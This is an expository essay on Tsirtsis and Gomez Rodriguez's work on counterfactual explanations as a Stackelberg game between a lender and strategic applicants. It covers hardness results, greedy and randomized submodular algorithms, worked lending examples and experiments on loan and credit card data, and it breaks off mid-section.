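# Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez on counterfactual explanations and strategic behavior

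## Explanations that people act on: background and the model

Banks, insurers and universities often use statistical predictions to decide whom to accept, and the people they turn down want to know what they would have to change. One kind of answer is a counterfactual explanation, a set of values for features such as income, debts and payment history that would have earned the applicant a positive decision. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020), Stratis Tsirtsis and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez give the example of a bank that refuses a customer a loan and tells her that she will get it if she cuts her credit card debt by 20%. She now has a reason to cut her debt by exactly that much. If thousands of customers follow such advice, the bank ends up lending to a population that its own advice has changed. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez ask what the bank should advise,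 and whom it should accept, to earn the most after everybody has responded.

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Tsirtsis was then a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, advised by Gomez Rodriguez. Five years later, Tsirtsis restated the model with cleaner definitions in his doctoral thesis, *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (2025).

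### Two literatures that had not met

Counterfactual explanations entered the debate on automated decisions through a law journal article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted a way to explain a decision without exposing the algorithm behind it. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She can be told this without anyone understanding the model's inner workings. Ideally, an explanation describes the smallest change that would alter the decision, an idea they take from the "closest possible world" in philosophy, though they allow that several different explanations may help a person more than the single nearest one. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one next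 time.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) devote *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* to the last of these uses. They call it recourse, a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things she can alter, such as her income but not her age. For a linear classifier (a model that adds up weighted features and says yes above a cutoff), their method finds the easiest permitted change that turns a no into a yes, or proves that none exists. They suggest sending the applicant a list of such changes, called a flipset. Their hypothetical applicant, refused credit, could reverse the decision by going from five credit cards to three, paying her debt down from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

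So this literature did expect people to act on explanations, but it left out how their actions affect the lender. Ustun and colleagues hold the model fixed, deal with one person at a time and look for the change that is easiest for her. They don't consider whether the bank would want to lend to her after the change. A person who opens the two accounts and leaves them nearly empty has followed the flipset exactly.

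Other researchers had been worrying about this sort of problem, though without any interest in explanations. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better when their parents own many books. If a school admitted children by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books that nobody read. The paper describes a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier, and "Contestant" studies it and may then change his features, at a cost. Jury succeeds when its verdict fits the features Contestant had *before* he changed them, so by construction every change counts as gaming, which can fool Jury but cannot make Contestant a better student.

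Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, thought this too gloomy, because some of the effort that people put into looking good also makes them better, and a sensible evaluator would want to encourage it. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both by studying, but he can also cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online. The teacher has to weight the two scores so that studying is the student's best use of his time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable grading scheme can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. They distinguish improvement, a change of features that raises the true chance of a good outcome, from gaming, a change that raises only the prediction.

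In both of these papers, people see the whole rule before they respond. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez study a case between full disclosure and secrecy, such as a bank that explains each refusal without publishing its rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) cites several later papers, from 2021 onward, in which people also have only partial knowledge of the classifier.

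### Predictions and decisions

A bank's decision policy is the rule it uses to turn a prediction, such as a 70% chance that an applicant will repay, into a decision to grant or refuse a loan. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would get a loan from a bank that requires at least 60%, but not from one that requires at least 80%.

Most work on counterfactual explanations treats a positive prediction from the model as an approval. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez separate the prediction from the decision. A loan applicant cares about getting the loan, and a bank can change its decision policy without changing the model. It can even refuse an applicant whose prediction is good enough, if the refusal would lead her to become a still safer borrower. The decision also determines whether there is an outcome to observe, since a person who never gets a loan neither repays it nor defaults.

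In NeurIPS's published reviews (2020), one of the three reviewers complained that the 2020 paper uses "beneficial decision" and "positive prediction" throughout without explaining how they differ, and the meta-review repeated the complaint. Another reviewer could not see what was counterfactual, in the technical sense, about the recommendations. Tsirtsis gives an answer in his thesis. He writes that researchers use "counterfactual explanation" for two questions that they often take to be the same: why did the model turn this person down, and what could she feasibly change to get a yes? He means the second. An explanation in his sense is closer to a recommendation, and the bank commits itself to granting the loan once the applicant has made the recommended change.

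### The game

An applicant has a feature vector x, a list of facts about her such as salary band, education and credit history. Each of the d features takes one of n values, so there are m = nᵈ possible vectors; three features with ten values each give 1,000. For every x there are then three quantities:

- P(x), the share of applicants who have those features at the start;
- P(y=1|x), the outcome, which is the probability that an applicant with those features repays;
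- π(x), the decision policy, which is the probability that the bank accepts her. Usually it is 0 or 1, though the definitions allow anything in between.

Changing from x to x′ has a cost c(x,x′) for the applicant, in money, time or effort. Changing back may have a different cost.

The interaction is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. In the thesis, Tsirtsis illustrates the advantage of moving first with two friends, Layla and Frank, who would each hate to attend a concert alone. Layla prefers Bach and Frank prefers Stravinsky. If Layla goes to the Bach concert and then invites Frank, they will both hear Bach.

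The decision maker moves first, fixing a policy π and an explanation set A of at most k feature vectors. The cap keeps outsiders from piecing together the whole policy. The policy must accept every vector in A with certainty. The decision maker then gives each rejected applicant one explanation from A, and she either changes her features to match it or stays as she is. An insurer's online simulator could work like this. A customer would type in her details and learn either that she qualifies for a deal or what would make her qualify.

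Whether she makes the change comes down to a comparison. At present her chance of a yes is π(x). If she moves to x′ it is 1, and she has paid c(x,x′). She follows the explanation when 1 − c(x,x′) is at least π(x), or, rearranged, when

c(x,x′) ≤ 1 − π(x).

The unit of cost is therefore the value of a certain approval. An applicant whom the bank rejects outright will put up with any change that costs her 1 or less. One who already had a 0.3 chance will go no further than 0.7. The thesis gives the name region of adaptation to the set of all the feature values worth moving to from x:

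R(x) = { x′ : π(x′) − c(x,x′) ≥ π(x) }.

Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez assume that applicants do not know the policy, which is slightly inconsistent with a rule that requires each applicant to compare the offer with π(x), her current chance of acceptance. The inconsistency disappears if π(x) can only be 0 or 1, because an applicant who is refused can then infer that hers is 0. One of the NeurIPS reviewers advised them to define the policy that way from the start, since the values in between add little to the results.

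The responses then reshuffle the population. After everybody has moved, the people at a given x′ are those who began there and had no reason to leave, plus those who received x′ as their explanation and found it worth the cost. Write P(x; π, A) for the new shares. The decision maker's utility is its average profit over this new population:

u(π, A) = Σₓ P(x; π, A) · π(x) · (P(y=1|x) − γ).

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, is the decision maker's cost of accepting one person, measured in good outcomes. For a bank, it is the cost of making a loan, measured in repaid loans; for a university, it would be the cost of teaching a student, measured in graduates. It is also the break-even chance of a good outcome, so a bank with γ = 0.6 loses money, on average, on anyone whose chance of repaying is under 60%. If nobody changed in response to the policy, the best policy would be the threshold rule,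 which accepts exactly those people whose chance of a good outcome is at least γ.

It remains to say who hears what. The bank takes the explanations in A that fall within the applicant's region of adaptation, and gives her the one with the best outcome:

e(x) = the x′ in A ∩ R(x) with the highest P(y=1|x′).

If A contains no explanation that the applicant would follow, the bank's choice of explanation doesn't affect its profit, because she will stay where she is. In the thesis, she then receives the lowest-cost explanation in A. The model breaks with earlier work, in which Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change and Ustun and colleagues for the lowest-cost one. Here the applicant's cost only limits which explanations she will follow, and within that limit the bank picks what is best for itself. Critics and authors interpret this very differently.

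### A small lending case

In an invented example, a bank uses the threshold rule with γ = 0.6 and looks at a single feature, card debt, which takes four values.

| Card debt | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying | Decision | Cost of getting down to $4,000 | Cost of getting down to $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 20% | 0.9 | accept | – | – |
| $4,000 | 30% | 0.7 | accept | – | – |
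| $5,000 | 30% | 0.4 | reject | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| $7,000 | 20% | 0.2 | reject | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Without explanations, no applicant changes their features. The bank earns 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) from the first group and 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.6) from the second, for a total of 0.09 per applicant.

Now suppose the explanation set contains both accepted values, $2,000 and $4,000. A customer who owes $5,000 would follow either one, since both cost her less than 1. The bank tells her $2,000, because people with that little debt repay more often. For a customer who owes $7,000, getting down to $2,000 costs 1.4, which is more than the loan is worth to her. The bank instead tells her $4,000, which she follows because it costs her 0.9. Half of the applicants now owe $2,000 and half owe $4,000. The bank accepts all of them and earns 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, more than twice what it made before.

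A bank that always recommended the easiest change that would get a customer the loan would have told the $5,000 customer to cut her debt by 20%, to $4,000. She would have kept 0.7 of the loan's value (1 − 0.3) instead of the 0.2 she keeps now. The bank would have earned 0.14.

### If the bank publishes its rule instead

The bank would earn the same 0.14 if it kept the threshold rule and published it on its website. Customers would then choose their own targets, and those who owe $5,000 would reduce their debt only to $4,000, since they would see that this is enough.

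The companion paper *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues, 2019; published in *Management Science* in 2024) keeps the features, the outcomes, γ and the notion of utility, but has the decision maker disclose its entire policy. Each person then moves to the x′ that maximizes π(x′) − c(x,x′), without receiving an explanation. In the thesis, Tsirtsis calls this complete transparency and the game with explanations partial transparency.

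A bank that has published everything can no longer choose which target each person sees, so it can steer people only through the policy itself. Sometimes it does best by accepting some people only with a certain probability. Tsirtsis and colleagues give an example with three feature values, where 10% of people have an outcome of 1.0, 40% have 0.7 and 50% have 0.4, and γ is 0.1. Moving up one step costs 0.3, and going from the bottom directly to the top costs 1.2. A decision maker who ignored people's responses would accept everybody, since every outcome is above 0.1, and would get a utility of 0.48. The best published policy always accepts the top group, accepts the middle group with probability 0.7 and never accepts the bottom group. People at the bottom then move to the middle, where they have a 0.7 chance of being accepted. People in the middle are indifferent between staying and moving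 up, but they move too because the model breaks ties in favor of the better outcome. Utility rises to 0.66.

In the game with explanations, the bank cannot use such a lottery for the targets, because it has guaranteed approval to anyone who does what it recommends. It instead controls who knows what.

### What the model takes for granted

The whole construction rests on several assumptions, and the NeurIPS meta-review called some of them strong.

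- The decision maker knows what every change would cost every applicant. In the thesis Tsirtsis points out that earlier work on strategic behavior assumes the same. It is a lot to know all the same: in the lending case, a bank that wrongly put the $5,000 customer's cost of reaching $2,000 at 0.8 when it was really 1.1 would give her advice that she ignores, and would lose a customer whom the $4,000 target would have won.
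- It also knows the true outcome probabilities, so that the model's 70% really is 70%, and it knows how many applicants start out at each feature value.
- There are few possible feature values. Tsirtsis and colleagues defend this by noting that lenders often boil a person down to a handful of summary figures such as a credit score, and the thesis adds that people can more easily check a policy over a short list before they put it to use.
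- Applicants do not compare notes. Each knows her own explanation and nothing about anyone else's. If the customer who owes $5,000 heard from her neighbor that the bank had told him $4,000, she would have no reason to go on to $2,000.
- Outcome probabilities stay fixed when people change. A customer who pays her debt down to $2,000 becomes exactly as good a risk as the people who owed $2,000 all along. Every change is then improvement and none of it is gaming, the reverse of what Hardt and colleagues assumed. One NeurIPS reviewer, who listed this among the strong assumptions, doubted that the opposite one was any more reasonable, and Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez themselves concede that theirs is likely to fail in practice.

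## Choosing the explanations and the decision rule: hardness results and algorithms

Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez begin with a bank that already has a decision policy and only needs to choose explanations for it. They then let the bank choose the policy and the explanations together. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best choice in either case, so they look for algorithms that provably come close.

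### Why there is a limit on explanations

Under a fixed policy, adding an explanation never lowers the bank's profit, so a bank concerned only with profit would allow every accepted feature vector as an explanation. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez limit the bank to k explanations to protect its trade secrets. Otherwise, someone could pretend to be many different applicants, for example by entering invented details into an online credit score simulator, and collect an explanation each time.

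The limit protects the policy only partly. A simulator also shows each visitor whether he qualifies, so someone who tried every combination of features could learn the whole policy without reading the explanations. A small k reduces only what the explanations reveal beyond those results.

### Why the best set is hard to find

Suppose a bank accepts 200 different feature vectors and will use ten of them as explanations. It has about 22 quadrillion sets of ten to choose from. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

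Their proof uses Set Cover, a problem that Richard Karp included in his famous 1972 list of hard problems. It starts from a collection of elements and several sets that each contain some of them, and asks whether k of the sets are enough to cover every element. Any such puzzle can be rewritten as a lending problem:

- Each element becomes a type of applicant. All the types are equally common, their chance of repaying is exactly γ, and the bank rejects them.
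- Each set becomes a feature vector that nobody has at the start. Its outcome is 1, and the bank accepts it.
- Moving from an element to a set costs nothing if the set contains the element. Otherwise it costs 2, which is more than any applicant would pay.

The paper's toy case has two elements, u1 and u2, and two sets, S1 = {u1, u2} and S2 = {u2}. Half the applicants start at u1 and half at u2, and the bank may use one explanation. If it chooses S1, everybody follows the explanation and is sure to repay, so the bank earns 1 − γ per applicant. If it chooses S2, only the applicants at u2 can follow the explanation, and the bank earns half as much.

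In larger cases too, the bank's utility is (1 − γ) times the share of elements that its explanations cover, so it can reach 1 − γ only if k sets cover every element. A fast method for finding the best explanations would therefore also solve every instance of Set Cover.

The theorem is a worst-case result. No real bank has applicants who can each change either without effort or not at all, and the theorem does not show whether the cases banks meet in practice are easy to solve.

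### Picking explanations one at a time

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty explanation set. In each round it adds whichever explanation raises utility the most, and it stops after k rounds.

In the lending case with γ = 0.6, the bank earns 0.09 per applicant without explanations, 0.14 with $4,000 as its only explanation, and 0.18 with $2,000 as its only explanation. The greedy algorithm therefore picks $2,000 first. Adding $4,000 in the next round raises utility to 0.20. The $4,000 explanation now adds only 0.02, compared with 0.05 on its own, because the customers who owe $5,000 already have a better target and only those who owe $7,000 still need it.

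Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this always happens. Let f(A) be the bank's utility when it uses explanation set A with a fixed policy. They show that f is monotone, meaning that adding an explanation never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that adding an explanation to a set raises f by no more than adding the same explanation to any subset of that set.

The reason is easiest to see for a policy without lotteries. A type of applicant whom the bank rejects, x, brings in nothing until an explanation x′ comes within reach. It then brings in

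P(x) · (P(y=1|x′) − γ).

If these applicants already had an explanation x″ that they would follow, x′ matters only if its outcome is better, and then it adds

P(x) · (P(y=1|x′) − P(y=1|x″)).

This can't be more than the first amount, because a bank that wants to make money only recommends values with an outcome of at least γ. It can't be negative either, because the bank always gives people the best explanation that they would follow. Summing over all the types gives the result for the whole population. For policies with lotteries, the proof also requires that people with better outcomes have better chances of acceptance.

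Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value for any function of this kind. Adding all k of the best explanations would close the gap between the current set and the optimum. By diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e, about 37%.

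A bank that uses the greedy algorithm gets at least 63% of the extra profit that the best k explanations could bring. The guarantee is stated for the bank's whole profit, including what it would have earned without explanations, but it also holds for the gain alone because subtracting a constant from f changes neither of its two properties.

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the bank more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the optimal utility unless P = NP. Blum, Naggita and colleagues (2026) prove this limit for a closely related problem in *Revealing Positive and Negative Role Models to Help People Make Good Decisions*. A school can present a limited number of role models at a career day, and its students will imitate a good one if the school presents one they know. Choosing which good role models to present is also a covering problem. The limit carries over to the bank because its utility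 in the Set Cover construction is exactly proportional to the number of elements covered.

The greedy algorithm runs for k rounds. In each round it tries up to m feature vectors, and it goes through up to m types of applicant to evaluate each one, so its running time grows as km². With three features that take ten values each, m is 1,000, and k = 20 gives about 20 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. With ten such features, m would be 10 billion and the algorithm would be too slow to use, which is why the model needs its assumption of few feature values.

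### Refusing people so that they improve

So far the bank's policy has been fixed. If the bank can change the policy too, it may do better by refusing some customers it could profitably accept.

In the lending case, suppose that customers who owe $4,000 could get down to $2,000 at a cost of 0.5. Their chance of repaying is 0.7, so the threshold rule accepts them and they have no reason to change. Suppose the bank instead refuses them, and tells both them and the customers who owe $5,000 to get down to $2,000. Both groups comply. Then 80% of the applicants owe $2,000, and the bank earns 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 per applicant, compared with 0.20 under the threshold rule with both explanations. The customers who owe $7,000 get no loan, because they can't get down to $2,000.

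Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez work out the best policy for any given explanation set A, provided that every explanation in A has an outcome of at least γ. The bank should accept an applicant with features x in two cases:

- x is itself one of the explanations in A; or
- P(y=1|x) ≥ γ, and A contains no x′ with a better outcome and a cost c(x,x′) of at most 1.

The bank should refuse everybody else. The proof considers one type of applicant at a time. If x is not an explanation, nobody moves there, so the decision about x affects only the people who start there. The bank would lose money by accepting people below γ as they are. People above γ are worth accepting unless they could move to a better type, in which case refusing them outright makes them willing to put the most effort into changing. The best policy therefore never needs to randomize decisions, and the bank can compute it with about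 km comparisons.

Sometimes the bank benefits from explanations only if it makes these refusals. In an example that Tsirtsis also uses in his thesis, every applicant the threshold rule rejects is too far from any accepted value to follow an explanation, so a bank that keeps the rule gains nothing from giving explanations. It gains only if it refuses some of the people it used to accept and gives them explanations that lead them to better values.

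Choosing the policy and the explanations together is NP-hard too. The Set Cover construction works almost unchanged, because the bank only breaks even if it accepts the construction's applicants as they are. But the bank only has to search over explanation sets, since a formula gives the best policy for each one. Let h(A) be the bank's utility from an explanation set A and its best policy.

### When an extra explanation does harm

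In the lending case, the bank earns 0.24 if it refuses customers who owe $4,000. If it added $4,000 to its explanations, it would have to accept them all, and its profit would fall back to 0.20. So h, unlike f, is not monotone.

Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez prove this with an example that has three feature values and γ = 0.1. Value 1 has 10% of the applicants and an outcome of 1.0, value 2 has 80% and an outcome of 0.5, and value 3 has 10% and an outcome of 0.4. Every possible move has a cost below 1, including 0.3 for moving from value 2 to value 1 and 0.4 for moving from value 3 to value 1. The paper gives the utility for {1} and {1, 2}, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

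| Explanation set | Who moves | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody; the bank accepts everyone | 0.44 |
| {1} | Applicants at 2 and 3 move to 1 | 0.90 |
| {2} | Applicants at 3 move to 2 | 0.45 |
| {1, 2} | Applicants at 3 move to 1 | 0.50 |

With {1}, the bank refuses 90% of the applicants, even though it could accept each of them at a profit, and all those refused improve at their own expense. If the set also includes value 2, the bank has to accept the applicants who already have that value. They no longer improve, and the bank loses 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.40.

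Adding value 2 raises h by 0.01 if the set is empty but lowers it by 0.40 if the set already contains value 1. The returns still diminish, and the paper proves that h is submodular in every case. Because adding an explanation can lower h, the best set may have fewer than k explanations even when the bank has no secrets to protect.

The career-day problem can instead lose its diminishing returns. If the school may also warn students about bad role models, an extra warning never hurts, but it can help more after other warnings than before them. A student who knows one good role model and two bad ones, and who picks at random, gains a little from the first warning and much more from the second, which leaves only the good one. Blum and colleagues construct cases with n students in which the greedy algorithm gets less than 2/(√n + 2) of the best result, a share that shrinks toward zero as n grows.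 The bank's problem still has diminishing returns, which is enough for a guarantee, though a weaker one than before.

### Adding chance to the greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for submodular functions in general if adding an element can lower the function's value. An early pick may look best but prevent later picks from adding much, and the algorithm never removes a pick. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez don't examine whether this can happen with their function h. They use a randomized version that Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues published in *Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (2014). In each round, it picks at random from the k candidates that would add the most.

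The algorithm also needs 2k dummy candidates that add nothing to any set, so picking one amounts to skipping a round. In the lending model, a dummy is a feature vector that no applicant has, with an outcome of γ and a cost of 2 to move to or from any other feature vector. Since the algorithm makes only k picks, at least k dummies are always left, so the top k candidates never have to include one that would lower utility.

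In the three-value example with k = 2, value 1 would at first add 0.46, value 2 would add 0.01, and value 3 and the dummies would add nothing. The top two are values 1 and 2, so the algorithm tosses a coin to choose between them.

- If it picks value 1, both of the other real values would now lower utility. The top two are dummies, and the algorithm ends with {1} and a utility of 0.90.
- If it picks value 2, value 1 would add another 0.05 and a dummy nothing. A second coin toss decides between {1, 2}, with a utility of 0.50, and {2} alone, with 0.45.

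This gives 0.69 on average. The plain greedy algorithm would have done better here, provided it stopped once no further choice helped, because it would have picked value 1 and kept the 0.90.

Because the algorithm picks at random, each candidate has a chance of at most 1/k of being picked in any round. Buchbinder and colleagues use this to show that the best set, when combined with the algorithm's picks after i rounds, keeps at least (1 − 1/k)ⁱ of its value on average. They then follow the same gap-closing argument as for the plain greedy algorithm and get an expected value of at least (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹ times the optimum, which is at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the optimum.

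The guarantee, as Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez state it, can be very weak. Applied to their own example, it ensures only 0.90/e, or about 0.33, while a bank that gives no explanations earns 0.44. Even the sharper factor of one half for k = 2 ensures only 0.45.

The guarantee can again be applied to the gain alone. If the bank follows the best policy for its explanation set, it never does worse with explanations than without them, because it could always keep the threshold rule, under which explanations never lower its utility. So h(A) minus the utility without explanations is never negative, and it is still submodular. The algorithm uses only differences in h, so subtracting this constant doesn't change its picks. In the example, the guarantee becomes 0.44 + 0.46/e, or about 0.61, and with the sharper figure for k = 2 it becomes 0.67. The bank can also run the algorithm several times and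 keep the best result. Each run here has an even chance of finding the optimum, so five runs would find it 97% of the time.

The running time grows as km², as before. *Practical 0.385-Approximation for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Cardinality Constraint* (2024) raises the guaranteed share from 0.368 to 0.385 with an algorithm meant for actual use. Buchbinder and colleagues cite a proof that rules out any guarantee above 0.491 when k is small compared with the number of candidates.

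### A share for every group

All of these algorithms favor large groups, because the value of an explanation depends on how many people will follow it. This matters when people can't leave their group. A customer over 60 can't use an explanation that would require her to be 35, so if the bank uses all k explanations for younger customers, she has nothing she can act on.

To prevent this, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez divide the feature vectors into groups, such as age groups, and give each group i its own limit dᵢ, with the limits adding up to k. With four age groups and k = 32, each group might get a limit of eight. The sets that respect these limits form a partition matroid. The group limits can reduce profit, because they may rule out the best choice available under the overall limit of k.

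For a fixed policy, the greedy algorithm still works if it skips candidates from groups that have reached their limit. Its general guarantee falls from 63% to 50% of the best possible gain, although a slower algorithm by Călinescu and colleagues restores the 63%. When nobody can change groups, as with age, the groups are independent and the greedy algorithm in effect runs separately within each. It therefore guarantees 63% of the best possible gain for each group within its limit.

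Blum and colleagues show that if the school presents only good role models and divides its budget equally among a fixed number of groups, each group still gets a constant fraction of what it would have gained from the whole budget. This follows from diminishing returns. With four groups, for example, the best quarter of the picks a group would have made with the full budget provides at least a quarter of the total gain.

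If the policy can change too, the bank needs an algorithm that handles both group limits and explanations that lower its profit when added. Buchbinder and colleagues gave a fast one that guarantees a quarter of the optimum. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints*, have since raised the guarantee to 0.401 with a deterministic algorithm, for group limits as well as for a single overall limit. But group limits only cap how many explanations each group gets. The bank has no reason to leave them unfilled when the policy is fixed, but when it can also refuse people to make them improve, its most profitable set may leave some unfilled, and a group can again end up with few explanations or none.

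## Tests on loan and credit card data, and whether the improvement would be real

In the NeurIPS paper, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez ran their algorithms on two public datasets. One holds 1,266,817 loans that the American lending platform LendingClub granted between 2007 and 2018. The other covers 30,000 credit card customers of a bank in Taiwan. A good outcome is full repayment for the loans and no default in the following month for the card customers.

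A real lender had already accepted everyone in both datasets, so the people the simulated bank turns down are the riskier half of an approved group. The people LendingClub refused are missing from the data.

### From records to feature values

The algorithms need a short list of possible feature values, so Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez grouped people with similar numbers into clusters and treated each cluster as a single value. They formed 400 clusters from the five features in the loan data: the amount requested, length of employment, ratio of debt to income, FICO credit score and declared annual income. For the card data, they formed 100 clusters from the nine numerical features, such as recent bills and overdue payments. Combining these clusters with two marital statuses, four age groups and four levels of education gives 3,200 feature values.

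To estimate the outcome at each value, they tried four standard types of classifier and chose logistic regression for both datasets. It predicted 89.9% of the loans and 80.4% of the card customers correctly. Clustering seems to lose little information, since Tsirtsis reports in his thesis that accuracy on the card data was 80.49% with clusters and 80.59% without. But accuracy only measures how often yes-or-no predictions are correct, while the bank's profit depends on the probabilities themselves.

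This matters because of how they set γ, the cost of an acceptance. Neither dataset records that cost, so they used the median outcome, which makes the threshold rule accept half of the people. This gives γ = 0.97 for the loans and γ = 0.85 for the cards. With γ = 0.97, the bank can earn at most 0.03 from a loan. An applicant who moves to a value with an estimated outcome of 0.99 would bring in 0.02 by that estimate, but if the estimate is two percentage points too high and her true chance of repaying is 0.97, she brings in nothing.

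### How far people are willing to go

The cost of a change is

c(x,x′) = α · maxₗ |Qₗ(x′) − Qₗ(x)|,

where Qₗ is the applicant's percentile on feature l, written as a fraction, and α sets how hard it is to change. The cost is infinite if the change involves a feature that people can't alter. Ustun and colleagues had proposed the largest percentile shift as a measure for audits, to show how difficult a model makes it for people to reverse a decision. Here it has to predict whether they will actually try.

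An applicant the bank refuses outright will accept any cost up to 1, so she will change a feature by up to 1/α. This limit is 10 percentile points if α = 10 and 50 if α = 2, the value used in most of the tests.

A 50-point shift would take an applicant from earning more than 30% of the customers to earning more than 80% of them. Since the cost function counts only the largest shift, she could also move her debts, credit score and length of employment by 50 points each at no extra cost. In the loan data, all five features are treated as changeable, even the FICO score. But in the credit card data, age group, education and marital status are fixed, and a record of overdue payments can only get worse. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that a more realistic cost function is possible, but leave it outside their paper.

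### What the bank earned

They compared their algorithms with three baselines, all of which use the threshold rule:

- **No explanation:** rejected applicants learn nothing and stay where they are.
- **Minimum cost:** the bank chooses the explanations that make the average cost of reaching the nearest one as low as possible, in the spirit of earlier work on recourse.
- **Diverse:** the bank chooses the explanations that give as many rejected applicants as possible at least one they would follow.

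Like the baselines, the greedy algorithm keeps the threshold rule, so it differs from them only in its explanations. The randomized algorithm chooses both the explanations and the decision policy. In the main comparison, the bank could use 5% of the feature values as explanations, which is 20 for the loan data and 160 for the credit card data.

Both algorithms earned more than every baseline at every value of α tested. Choosing the policy and the explanations together gained the most when change was easy, and the advantage was clearer in the card data. There, explanations alone led few people to improve. Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez attribute this to the features that customers can't change, since someone with a history of late payments may have no way to reach a value that the threshold rule accepts. Once the bank could also refuse people whom it would otherwise have accepted, a large share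 of them improved. In the loan data, many people improved even under the threshold rule.

The algorithms unsurprisingly outperformed the minimum-cost and diverse baselines, since they maximize the quantity on which they were scored and the baselines do not. The scoring also uses the same population and estimated outcomes that the algorithms used. It is more informative that they needed so few explanations. In the loan data with α = 2, a small number already gave a clear gain over all the baselines, so a bank could protect its trade secrets without giving up much profit.

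### Applicants who compare notes, and applicants over 59

The model assumes that applicants don't share their explanations. To test what happens when they do, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez used the loan data and gave each applicant some probability of hearing one more explanation, picked at random from the bank's set, and following whichever suited her better. Tsirtsis gives the probabilities as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Even at 0.9, the bank did significantly better than it would have by giving no explanations.

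The invented lending case suggests why. With both $2,000 and $4,000 in the set, the bank earns 0.20 per applicant if customers don't share their explanations. A leak reduces profit only when a customer who owes $5,000 hears about the $4,000 target. If each customer has a 0.9 chance of hearing a random extra explanation, that happens to 45% of this group, and the bank still earns about 0.17. But the test assumes each person hears at most one leaked explanation. If customers posted all their explanations on a forum, everyone could pick the one that was easiest to follow, and profit in the lending case would fall to 0.14.

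A further test used the card data, with 32 explanations and α = 2. The greedy algorithm gave nearly all of the explanations to the large groups between 25 and 59, and none to customers over 59. Adding a limit for each age group fixed this and made the average rise in outcome among rejected customers more even across the groups. The paper doesn't report how much profit the bank lost as a result.

### Improvement by assumption

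No one in these tests saw an explanation. The simulation moved records from one feature value to another and, following the model's assumption of fixed outcomes, gave each record the outcome associated with its new value. All the "improvement" in the results comes from this assumption.

The usual reason to doubt that the improvement would be real is Goodhart's law, which says that when people have an incentive to hit a measure, it stops measuring what it used to. Customers with small card debts may repay reliably because they are careful with money. A customer who borrows from her brother to pay off her card will look just like them, but she still owes the money and may be no more careful than before. In the loan data, the income figure is what the applicant declared, so an applicant could raise it by typing in a larger number.

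In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove a formal version of this worry. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more will improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but they are only gaming the screening if good programmers merely happen to contribute more. The company's past data can be identical in both cases, because skill and contributions can be correlated whichever way the causation runs.

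They define a decision rule's improvement as the average true outcome after people respond to the rule, minus the average before. They prove that finding a rule with positive improvement is at least as hard as discovering what causes what. Anyone with a reliable method for designing such rules could work out the causal structure by applying the method to a series of suitably constructed problems, so a bank can't avoid the causal question by using a better algorithm.

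Dropping every feature that isn't a cause is not enough either, because whether people improve depends on how hard the features are to change as well as on which ones are causes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule uses only a symptom of quality and people still improve, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier for them than faking the symptom alone.

The fixed outcomes in the 2020 model are a strong causal claim, because they imply that every changeable feature affects repayment exactly as much as the correlations in the data suggest.

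### How much gaming the bank could survive

In his thesis, Tsirtsis reports a test of what happens when this claim is false. It comes from the companion study, in which the bank publishes its whole policy instead of giving explanations. The data are the same card records, and people are willing to shift a feature by up to about 30 percentile points. When someone moves from x to x′, her true chance of a good outcome becomes

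V · P(y=1|x′) + (1 − V) · P(y=1|x).

V is the share of the apparent improvement that is real. It varies randomly, with a distribution controlled by a parameter λ. V is usually close to 1 when λ is near 0, so nearly all change is improvement, but as λ nears 1, V is usually close to 0 and nearly all change is gaming, as in the model of Hardt and colleagues.

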